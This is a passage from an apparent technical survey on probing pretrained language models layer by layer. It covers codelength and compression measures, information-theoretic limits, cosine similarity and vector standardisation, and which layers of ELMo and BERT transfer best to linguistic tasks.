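For example, suppose 16 words each have one of four possible labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits and the whole message takes 32. If a probe on layer A gives the correct labels a probability of 0.8 after four examples and 0.9 after eight, the message takes 4 × 2 + 4 × 0.32 + 8 × 0.15 = 10.5 bits. If a probe on layer B learns nothing from the first four examples, its probability for each correct label stays at 0.25. If it then also reaches 0.9 after eight, its message takes 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 0.15 = 17.2 bits. The two probes might have the same accuracy when trained on all the data, but layer B's message is longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

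Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with an MLP of two hidden layers. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Codelength, real labels | Codelength, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because a word's random label never changes with context and its real label sometimes does. But encoding the random labels took nearly twice as many bits, since the probe had to learn them word by word. Codelength separated real labels from random ones at layer 0 in all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them.

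For real labels, layer 1 has the shortest code. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random starting values. Layer 1 was ahead by 97.48 to 97.31 with one set and behind by 97.38 to 97.48 with another. The two layers' codelengths stayed well apart across five sets.

Codelength thus favours layer 1, while selectivity favours layer 2. They disagree because selectivity rewards a layer on which random labels are hard to learn, and plain codelength does not. The difference in units (bits versus percentages) is not the cause, since subtracting the real codelength from the random one also favours layer 2, by 602 to 419. This subtraction helps in judging how far a probe's accuracy could come from memorising, but it is not needed to find which layer makes tagging easiest.

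The online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly, through the number of examples the probe needs. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that do not reduce the total code length. On layer 1, the probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260.

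Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree. They do on most tasks, but not on named entities, where layer 1 has a shorter codelength than layer 2 under the variational code (27 to 30) and a longer one under the online code (27 to 26). The order also reverses when the task is to classify the relation between two marked phrases. When layers are this close, their ranking can depend on the choice of code.

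Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, turn codelength into a score that does not grow with the size of the dataset. They divide the cost of sending all $N$ labels without a model by the codelength:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L}$$

A compression of 1 means the probe saved nothing. In the toy example, layer A has a compression of 3.0 and layer B 1.9. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer compression to the weights of a scalar mix because it gives each layer its own score, whereas in a scalar mix one probe learns how much to draw on every layer.

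Compression scores are safer to compare across layers than across tasks. If 80 percent of the answers to a yes-or-no question are "no", knowing that frequency gives a compression of about 1.4 without any vectors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses codelength probing and explains it through the same online code.

### Whether a layer can add information

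Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to any layer profile that claims to show how much information each layer holds. They start from a definition. If $T$ is the label and $R$ the vector, the information that $R$ carries about $T$ is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one has the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe's expected loss on new data is never lower. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the better the probe, the tighter the bound. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(T)$ at 3.61 bits, and a deep MLP on multilingual BERT left 0.23, so the vectors supply roughly 3.4 bits or more.

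Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train, whatever its size. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the vectors encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false choice, because a probe can learn to predict labels from vectors only if the vectors carry information about those labels.

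The objection comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$$

A frozen model is a fixed function of the sentence, so the vectors of a layer, taken together, cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so no information is lost either. Every layer would then contain exactly as much information about the label as the raw text, and a profile of that information across layers would be flat.

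Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, because two lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for transformers that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2. They show that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different inputs give different vectors at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two inputs with the same vector. The proof does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, but it makes the assumption look reasonable.

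This conclusion is consistent with the gains that probes show above layer 0, because a probe gets only one word's vector, not the whole sentence. Suppose a corpus contains only the sentences "The children play outside" and "The play ended early", in equal numbers. Whether "play" is a verb or a noun is then 1 bit of information. ELMo's layer 0 vector for "play" ignores context, so it provides 0 bits, while the layer 1 vector can provide the full bit. The sentence already contained that bit, and layer 1 only moved it into the vector that the probe gets. The inequality still holds because the layer 1 vector is a function of the layer 0 vectors for every word in the sentence, not just "play".

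Context can therefore add information to a word's vector between layer 0 and layer 1. After that, if the vectors are unique, each one already identifies the whole sentence, and no higher layer can add anything. Yet in Liu and colleagues' results, BERT-base's great-grandparent score rises from 50.93 at layer 1 to 66.66 at layer 8, then falls to 62.87 at layer 12. By this argument, all three layers contain the full answer. The scores differ because a linear probe can extract more of it from some layers than from others.

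A layer's vectors can contain information that is hard to extract. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token texts from GPT-2's last layer. Their most thorough setting recovered 97.5 percent of the texts exactly but took 27.5 seconds per token on a GPU. In their comparison, the method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every text and took 0.65 seconds per token. Both methods need GPT-2's weights and the vectors at every position, and both try inputs until the model reproduces those vectors. A probe that multiplies a single vector by $W$ doesn't use the model's weights or the vectors at other positions, and it doesn't search over inputs.

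The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues also suggest that real probes do not measure information in the strict sense. In eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. If every BERT vector identifies its word, BERT cannot carry less information than fastText. But on parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 0.13 bits, even though the researchers had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed the impossible results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and recommended that future work define ease of extraction properly. They also note that a perfect probe would only measure how much the context helps to determine a word's label, which is a property of the language and would be the same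 for any model with unique vectors.

A natural objection to the advice to use the largest possible probe is that most users of probes want to know how easily information can be extracted. The advice follows only if the goal is to estimate total information. Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe to find what is easy to extract, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* describes its layer comparison in the same terms. Someone choosing a layer for a new task has limited labelled examples and usually a small classifier, so knowing that a layer determines the answer in principle is little help. Codelength measures ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to learn the task from the vectors.

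How easily a property can be extracted depends on the probe, however, and changing the probe can change the ranking. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results, ELMo's layer 2 scores 96.6 with a linear probe and the untrained LSTM scores 96.3. With an MLP probe, the untrained LSTM is ahead, at 97.1 to 97.0. These differences are small, but differences no larger than these sometimes decide which layer comes first in a profile.

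## Reading a layer without training on the task

Researchers can avoid choosing a probe by using a zero-shot readout, such as cosine similarity. It learns nothing from the task's labels, so it cannot memorise answers as a trained readout can. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, trained a network to name the relation between two words (synonym, antonym and so on), with five equally common answers. When they gave every English word a random vector, the network still scored 0.473, compared with about 0.2 for guessing, whereas cosine similarity between those vectors would have predicted nothing.

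"Zero-shot" has two other meanings in this field. One is prompting, where researchers ask the model a question in words, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and take its reply as the answer. This tests the whole model, including its ability to follow the question, and doesn't give separate scores for individual layers.

The other is training a probe in one language and testing it in another. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect ungrammatical English sentences and applied it to Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. This is still a trained readout, because they trained the probe on the same task with English labels, even though they used no Swedish ones.

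### From vectors to scores

Reimers and Gurevych tested BERT's last layer on sentence similarity by averaging its token vectors into one vector per sentence, then correlating the cosines between sentence vectors with human ratings. Researchers can repeat this test at every layer. Rank correlation compares only how the cosines and the ratings order the sentence pairs, so a layer can score well even if all its cosines lie between 0.8 and 0.9.

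Word similarity needs an extra step, because the model gives a word a new vector in every sentence. Vulić and colleagues ran each word through BERT-base in up to 100 sentences and averaged its vectors, leaving out the special markers that BERT adds to its input. They then compared the cosines of 1,888 word pairs with human ratings. They also tested analogies such as "walk is to walked as play is to what?". If the first three words have vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $c - a + b$. These are some of their scores by layer:

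| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, English | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.459 | 0.361 | 0.390 |
| Word similarity, Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.430 | 0.421 | 0.346 | 0.286 |
| Analogies, English | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.293 | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.229 |

Lower layers did best on all three. When the researchers encoded each word without a surrounding sentence, averaging layers 0 to 6 gave a mean word-similarity score of 0.561, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers. Vulić and colleagues conclude that knowledge about individual words is spread over several lower layers, and that averaging them beats any single layer. But the benefit was small in English, where the best similarity score from BERT-base was 0.518, compared with 0.513 for layer 1 alone.

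They also tested whether a word's vector matches its translation's. The best single layers were 3 to 5. This test isn't strictly zero-shot, because they first used 5,000 known translations to fit a map from one language's vectors to the other's.

Clustering and reranking need no such map. In clustering, an algorithm groups texts by their vectors without using the labels, and the score measures how well the groups match the real topics. Reranking works like retrieval, except that the evaluator sorts only a short list of candidate texts. Some layer profiles mix the two kinds of readout. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), for example, average clustering and reranking scores with those of trained classifiers in *Layer by Layer*.

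BERTScore, a metric for machine translation and other generated text, applies cosine similarity word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare a candidate sentence with a human reference. Each reference word gets the cosine of its closest match in the candidate, and the average over the reference is the recall:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \, \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

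Here $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the vectors of the reference's words, and the $c_j$ are the vectors of the candidate's words. Precision is the same calculation with the reference and candidate swapped, and the final score is the F1 of precision and recall. "Consumers prefer imported cars" can thus score well against "people like foreign cars", although the two sentences share only one word.

To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues computed this score at every layer for translations from a 2016 competition and kept the layer whose scores correlated best with human judgements. They chose layer 9 of 12 for BERT-base and 18 of 24 for BERT-large, but 5 of 12 for the base version of XLNet, another transformer, and 7 of 24 for the large version. This selection uses human ratings to fit one number, the layer, to the task. They ran their main tests on translations from 2018, which limits the risk that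 the choice suited only the 2016 data.

BERT-base does best at layer 9 for BERTScore and at layer 1 for English word similarity, although both use cosine similarity. BERTScore matches words as they occur in a sentence, while the word-similarity test averages each word's vectors across sentences, which removes much of the context's contribution.

### Why cosine can misjudge a layer

If a layer's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between two random words would average about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found it above 0 in every layer except ELMo's layer 0, which means the vectors in those layers crowd into a narrow cone. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. It also generally rose with depth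 in ELMo and BERT, although it was higher in BERT's layer 11 than in its layer 12.

A cosine similarity means little without a baseline from the same layer. If one word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but the vectors of random words in that layer average 0.99, then the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words, even though 0.95 looks high. Ethayarajh subtracts the random-pair average for this reason.

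Subtracting a baseline from the scores makes layers easier to compare, but it cannot correct the order of the pairs within a layer. Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScore by replacing each score $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of random sentence pairs, and note that this does not change BERTScore's ability to rank systems. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) uses a "cosine gap", the average similarity of translated sentences minus the average over all pairs, which also leaves the order of individual pairs unchanged.

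Correcting the vectors themselves can change the order. Suppose a layer gives four words these vectors:

| Word | Vector | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (10, 4) | (0, 4) |
| warm | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| cool | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| cold | (10, −4) | (0, −4) |

With the original vectors, "warm" has a cosine of 0.98 with "cool" and 0.96 with "hot", so it seems closer to "cool". The mean of the four vectors is (10, 0). Subtracting it changes the cosine of "warm" to 1 with "hot" and −1 with "cool". The first number is the same for every word, so it carries no information, but it made all four original vectors point in nearly the same direction. The original cosines therefore mostly reflected how far apart the second numbers were, and the 1 for "warm" is closer to the −1 for "cool" than to the 4 for "hot".

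Real layers have a similar problem, because a single dimension can supply most of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into each dimension's contribution, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and averaged these contributions over 500,000 random word pairs. In layer 11, one dimension supplied 88 percent of the average cosine in BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and more than 99 percent in XLNet. The dominant dimension in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

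These dimensions also affect which words look alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the most dominant dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new cosine similarities explained only 4.6 percent of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.9 percent at layer 0. Comparing cosine similarities across BERT's layers therefore mixes layers where the measure depends on the whole vector with layers where it depends on a few dimensions.

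The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the input, which have little to do with a word's meaning. They also affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the cosines. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted word probabilities, though the difference between the two effects was smaller in BERT.

Crowding remains a concern in newer work. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine as unreliable for models of program code and measures crowding at every layer in two ways. One is the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. This ratio is 0.96 for the four words above and would be 1 if all the vectors pointed the same way. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*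 (2026) adds IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions, because average cosine does not. For untrained similarity tests, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) instead recommends switching to a language model that has been adapted to read in both directions and then trained, without labels, to tell texts apart.

### Standardising the vectors

Subtracting the mean is not always enough. If one dimension still ranges from −100 to 100 while the others stay between −1 and 1, it will continue to decide the cosine. Standardising, also called z-scoring, deals with both problems by subtracting each dimension's mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

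$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising a layer of BERT-base takes 1,536 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 768 dimensions. All are computed from unlabelled text, so the readout still uses no task labels. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone brought most models closer to human judgements of word similarity, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary widely. Standardising helped in those layers too, and after it the late layers matched human judgements at least as well as the middle layers.

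Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested several corrections layer by layer. They took 50 to 200 occurrences of each word from Wikipedia, corrected the vectors, averaged them for each word, and scored the results on word similarity and analogies. They also used the vectors as frozen input to a large two-layer LSTM, which they trained on six sentence-level tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase. The effect was largest in XLNet:

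| Readout | Vectors | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, word tasks | uncorrected | 0.629 | 0.458 | 4 |
| Cosine, word tasks | all-but-the-top | 0.652 | 0.556 | 4 |
| Cosine, word tasks | standardised | 0.626 | 0.651 | 12 |
| Trained LSTM, sentence tasks | uncorrected | 0.770 | 0.702 | 5 |
| Trained LSTM, sentence tasks | standardised | 0.775 | 0.770 | 5 |

When similarity was measured by cosine, standardising the vectors turned XLNet's last layer from the worst into the best. So the uncorrected vectors' low score did not show that the last layer had lost information about words. But standardising does not settle which layer is best, because all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then removes the seven directions in which the vectors vary most, gave almost the same top score at layer 4 as standardising gave at layer 12.

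The change was smaller in BERT, whose best layer for cosine moved from 8 to 10. The averages that Sajjad and colleagues print for standardised BERT don't quite match their task scores, but layer 10 comes first either way. Even without correction, layer 8 is far from the layer 1 that Vulić and colleagues found for English word similarity. Both groups used the same size of BERT and averaged over sentences, so the difference may come from the word lists. Sajjad and colleagues also tested analogies and word pairs rated for relatedness as well as similarity.

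Other corrections did not improve the scores. Scaling every vector to length 1 left the results the same to two decimal places. Cosine similarity already divides by length, so this scaling could only affect how much each occurrence counted in a word's average, though Sajjad and colleagues call the result surprising. Rescaling every dimension to run from 0 to 1 lowered the scores, probably because it removes negative values and so pushes the vectors back into a cone.

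The two groups disagree about RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. Sajjad and colleagues found that standardising hurt RoBERTa's last two layers on their word tasks. They suspect that these layers vary so little that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise. Timkey and van Schijndel report that standardising improved every layer they tested except BERT's early layers.

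### Trained and untrained readouts of the same layer

Before dividing by the lengths of the vectors, cosine adds up the products $u_i v_i$ with equal weight. Standardising subtracts the means and gives dimension $i$ the weight $1/\sigma_i^2$. A trained similarity measure could instead use

$$s(u,v) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i v_i$$

and learn each weight $w_i$ from the labels. Suppose a layer encodes what a task needs in ten dimensions out of 768. A trained readout can pick out those ten, but in the cosine the other 758 can drown them out. A different layer might contain less of the relevant information but also less that interferes, and cosine would then favour that layer while a probe favoured the first.

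XLNet's scores fit this account. Standardising shifted the best layer for cosine similarity by eight, while the best layer for the trained network stayed at 5. After standardising, the trained network's scores for layers 3 to 12 were within about one point of each other on a 100-point scale. The comparison is imperfect because the trained network was tested on sentence tasks and cosine similarity on word tasks.

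In principle, standardising should make no difference to a linear probe, since the probe can absorb it into its own weights:

$$W\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b = \frac{W}{\sigma}\,x + \left(b - \frac{W}{\sigma}\,\mu\right)$$

where each column of $W$ is divided by the standard deviation of its dimension. The first step of an LSTM could do the same. Yet on deciding whether a passage answers a question, standardising raised the accuracy of the LSTM on XLNet's last layer from 66.6 to 82.2 percent. Training starts from random weights and runs for a limited time, so it may not find the right scale for a dimension that is hundreds of times larger than the others. Unscaled vectors can therefore distort trained profiles as well, though usually less than cosine profiles.

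Cosine also poorly predicts whether two vectors will work equally well for a probe. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* compares ways of representing a sentence as one vector, including the average over its words and the vector of BERT's opening marker. In Electra and DeBERTa, two models related to BERT, these two vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine near 0), yet linear probes on them scored about the same over 216 tasks. In a multilingual RoBERTa, the two vectors had a very high cosine, but their probe scores often differed widely. Crowding could explain the RoBERTa result, since even unrelated vectors have a high cosine in a narrow cone, but it cannot explain why nearly perpendicular vectors do equally well.

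A language model gives every sentence a probability without training on the task, so researchers can compare this probability with a probe as a test of grammaticality on the same sentences. Wang and colleagues did this with a linear probe in six models of one to nine billion parameters, adjusting the probability for sentence length. They made the probe's training data from 50,000 ordinary English sentences, inserting, deleting or shuffling words to produce bad versions. They then picked the best layer, usually a middle one, using held-out sentences of the same kind.

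The probe separated acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones better than probability did on three English benchmarks of grammatical acceptability that it had not been trained on. Probability did better on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in plausibility. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the benchmark.

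The probe's advantage also depended on the form of the test. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe scored a random acceptable Dutch sentence above a random unacceptable one 73 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for probability. But when the two sentences were nearly identical, probability was right 86 percent of the time and the probe 84 percent. Much of what makes a sentence probable, such as its topic and word choice, is the same in both members of such a pair and cancels out.

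Probability is computed from the model's final layer, not the layer that the probe used, through the output weights learned in pretraining. It combines the predictions for every word, while the probe gets only the last word's vector. The comparison shows that a trained readout of a middle layer can extract a distinction that the model's own output partly hides, but it cannot separate the effect of training the readout from the effect of changing layers.

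## Which layers of ELMo and BERT transfer best

Linear probes usually perform best on layer 1 of ELMo, the first above the word vectors, and on a layer somewhat past the middle of BERT. In both models, the last layer does worse than an earlier one on most tasks, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than ten points, depending on the model and the task.

### ELMo

When Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo, they compared its two LSTM layers on part-of-speech tagging and on word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the dictionary sense a word has in its sentence. For tagging, they trained a linear classifier on each layer. Layer 1 scored 97.3 percent and layer 2 scored 96.8. For disambiguation, they averaged the vectors of all the words that share a sense in a hand-labelled corpus, then gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. Layer 2 scored 69.0 F1 and layer 1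 scored 67.4, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense in the dictionary.

Peters and colleagues concluded that lower layers represent syntax better and higher layers represent meaning better. But they tested syntax with a trained classifier and meaning with a nearest-average rule, which may partly explain why different layers did better on the two tasks.

In the larger suite of tasks used by Liu and colleagues, ELMo's layer 1 does best overall. The average score over nine tasks is 64.40 at layer 0, 79.05 at layer 1 and 77.72 at layer 2. In the full results, layer 1 beats layer 2 on 20 of 21 scores. Its lead is 0.05 points on named entities and 9.64 points on finding the parts joined by "and" or "or". The exception is naming the role of a preposition, where layer 2 scores 75.44 and layer 1 scores 74.12. That task is a kind of word sense disambiguation, so it fits the earlier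 result, although layer 1 scores higher on the closely related task of naming a preposition's function.

In a network with only two contextual layers, layer 1 might win just because it isn't the last. Deeper variants help to check this. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained a four-layer LSTM and a six-layer transformer on the same news text as the original ELMo. Like ELMo, the transformer variant consists of a left-to-right model and a right-to-left one. Liu and colleagues probed all three, and their 21 scores give these means:

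| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, 2 LSTM layers | 65.5 | 81.7 | 79.4 | | | | |
| ELMo, 4 LSTM layers | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 78.7 | | |
| ELMo, 6 transformer layers | 65.2 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 77.9 |

In the four-layer LSTM, layer 1 is still the best on 18 of the 21 scores, and the mean score falls with each higher layer. The transformer has a broad peak from layer 2 to layer 4. Its best layer varies from 1 to 5 depending on the task and is never 6.

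The architecture comparison by Peters and colleagues also included a 16-layer convolutional network, which computes each vector from a window of nearby words. For part-of-speech tagging, the best layer was the first in the LSTM, the second in the transformer and the third in the convolutional network. Liu and colleagues got a slightly better tagging score from the transformer's first layer than from its second (97.09 versus 96.93), so it is uncertain which layer is best when scores are this close.

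The best layer for coreference depends on the test, even within one model, and two tests on the same models found opposite trends with depth. Peters and colleagues tested whether a pronoun's vector was most similar to that of the noun it refers to. This method, which needed no training, worked best near the top of every network, with peak accuracies between 52 and 57 percent. A rule that picks the first noun in the sentence that agrees with the pronoun in number gets 47 percent. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to decide whether two mentions refer to the same thing. In the four-layer LSTM, the probes got steadily worse with depth, from 73.57 at layer 0 to 68.36 at layer 4. The two tests also used different items, so the difference in method may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

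### BERT

BERT's scores rise over more layers than ELMo's before they fall. The rise and fall are easy to see in supertagging, where each word gets a detailed grammatical label that records what it must combine with, such as a verb that needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. In BERT-large, accuracy on this task goes from 71.06 percent at layer 0 to 94.28 at layer 16, then drops to 87.65 at layer 24. These are some of the BERT-large scores from Liu and colleagues:

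| Task | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertagging | 71.06 | 88.51 | 91.56 | 92.82 | 94.28 | 93.06 | 87.65 |
| Part of speech | 89.84 | 95.61 | 96.36 | 96.48 | 96.67 | 96.10 | 92.60 |
| Named entities | 53.95 | 71.13 | 76.99 | 83.00 | 84.34 | 84.25 | 74.83 |
| Grammatical errors | 13.44 | 24.06 | 33.34 | 37.27 | 45.37 | 46.07 | 41.29 |
| Event factuality | 52.81 | 65.06 | 68.56 | 72.44 | 74.27 | 75.92 | 72.65 |
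| Mean of all 21 scores | 65.51 | 75.69 | 78.95 | 81.13 | 83.95 | 83.07 | 77.30 |

Layers 16 and 17 of BERT-large have nearly the same mean. Most of the decline comes in the last four layers, and using the last layer, 24, for all these tasks gives a lower mean than using layer 8.

BERT-base's mean score falls only 2.1 points from its peak at layer 9 to layer 12, compared with 6.6 points in BERT-large. Its supertagging score rises from 71.45 to 93.67 at layer 8, then falls to 92.21 at layer 12. The last layer is not the best for any score in either model, and the best layers range from 6 to 11 in BERT-base and from 13 to 21 in BERT-large.

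Layers score much closer together when a larger network is trained on top of the frozen vectors. In the named entity experiment by Devlin and colleagues, which used a two-layer recurrent network, BERT-base's layer 0 scored 91.0, only 4.6 points below the second-to-last layer. With linear probes, layer 0 scored 53.50 and the best layer 82.71. The recurrent network can compute much of the context itself, so its score depends less on which layer supplies its input.

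Factual knowledge is also spread across layers. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020) tested every layer of BERT on knowledge base completion, which means supplying the missing part of a fact. Intermediate layers contributed 17 to 60 percent of the knowledge found, and different kinds of knowledge emerged at different rates. More recently, Skean and colleagues compared layers on MTEB in three architectures. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last layer, with average gains of 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often around the middle.

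### Specialisation for the pretraining task

The usual explanation for the decline, which Liu and colleagues share, is that the top layers specialise in the pretraining task and retain fewer general features. Peters and colleagues had already suggested this in their architecture comparison. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* describes the same pattern in vision, where the middle layers of networks pretrained to colour images were better for classification.

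To test whether upper layers are more specialised for language modelling, Liu and colleagues used language modelling itself as a probing task. If upper layers are more specialised, neighbouring words should be easier to predict from them than from lower layers.

1. Freeze an ELMo model and discard the classifiers that predict the next and the previous word.
2. Train new ones on the vectors of one layer, using 6.2 million words of news text that the model had not seen.
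3. Measure their perplexity on another 1.6 million words.
4. Repeat for every layer, and compare the perplexities with the probing scores.

Perplexity is another way to express the cross-entropy loss. If the loss is $\mathcal{L}$ bits per word,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\mathcal{L}}$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 40 means the classifier is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words.

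In both LSTM versions, perplexity fell from layer to layer, and the probing scores mostly fell as well. Layers that predicted words better were therefore worse at most other tasks, as hypothesized. The researchers conclude that layers trade off general features against task-specific ones.

The four-layer LSTM fits this explanation less well than it first appears. Liu and colleagues note that layers 1 and 2 had very similar perplexities, yet the mean probing score drops by 1.6 points between them, more than it drops between layers 2 and 4. If specialisation in word prediction caused the decline, the largest drop should not come where word prediction hardly improves.

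The transformer fits the pattern even less well. As expected, its top layer was the best at predicting words and had the lowest mean probing score of the six layers. But perplexity did not fall steadily through the middle layers, and probing scores rose from layer 1 to layer 3 before declining. Liu and colleagues therefore describe only LSTM layers as increasingly task-specific with depth.

Even a perfect match between the two sets of scores would not establish the cause. The top layer was trained to feed a word-prediction classifier, so it would be surprising if another layer did that job better. The test shows that the layer best suited to word prediction is not the best for other tasks. To show that specializing in word prediction makes a layer less useful for other tasks, researchers would have to change the pretraining task and see whether the scores across layers change.

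### How masked-word training changes the vectors

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) did change the training task. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, training text and starting weights on three tasks: predicting the next word, recovering masked words as BERT does, and translating. For translation, they studied the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence. They report that their findings held when they repeated the experiments with other random starting weights, two language pairs and several amounts of data.

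They first measured how much a vector reveals about which word it represents. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its word. This is highest when every cluster contains a single word, because the cluster then identifies the word exactly. It falls when clusters mix different words, which means some of the word's identity has become harder to read from the vector.

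In the next-word model, this information declined all the way up, which makes sense because the top vector at "play" is used to predict the next word. In the translation encoder it declined much less. In the masked-word model it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the decline context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction.

The recovery is consistent with the data-processing inequality because this measurement covers one position at a time. Attention can bring information about a word back to its own position from other positions that received some of it earlier.

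When a word had been replaced at random, the researchers could measure information about the input word separately from information about the word the model should predict. In higher layers, information about the input word decreased and information about the word to be predicted increased. This suggests that the upper layers build a prediction from the context rather than only restoring the input.

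To link this to grammar, Voita and colleagues took occurrences of 100 words, found the nearest vectors to each, and counted how often these neighbours had the same supertag. In the masked-word model, they matched less often in the higher layers. This resembles BERT's decline on supertagging, and suggests that the decline happens because the middle layers group words by their role in the sentence and the top layers regroup them by identity.

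This is the best available account of BERT's decline, though it rests on models half as deep as BERT-base and trained on far less text. Nearest neighbours also depend on distances between vectors, and word identity could dominate those distances in the top layers even if a linear probe could still find the grammatical information just as easily. Word-similarity tests by Vulić and colleagues provide some independent support. BERT-base's English scores fall until layer 9 and recover slightly by layer 12, but the Finnish scores keep falling.

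If the decline comes from predicting words at the top layer, translation encoders should not show it, because their top layer passes its vectors to a separate decoder instead of predicting words. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks in which phrase-labelling scores rose and then fell across the layers of language models, but kept rising to the top layer of translation encoders.

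However, an upper layer can get worse at tagging without being trained to predict words directly. In the original ELMo experiments, Peters and colleagues also tested CoVe, a two-layer LSTM encoder trained for translation. Its part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.3 percent at the first layer to 92.8 at the second, the same half-point drop as in ELMo, while its word sense score rose from 59.4 to 64.7.

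### Pretraining on other tasks

Liu and colleagues changed the pretraining task more widely. They trained the original two-layer ELMo architecture from scratch on the Penn Treebank, once as a language model and once on each of eleven supervised tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, supertagging and finding grammatical links between words. All twelve networks had the same design and read the same text, so only the training signal differed. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear probes on nine target tasks. These are the average scores for some of the networks:

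| Pretraining task | Text | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
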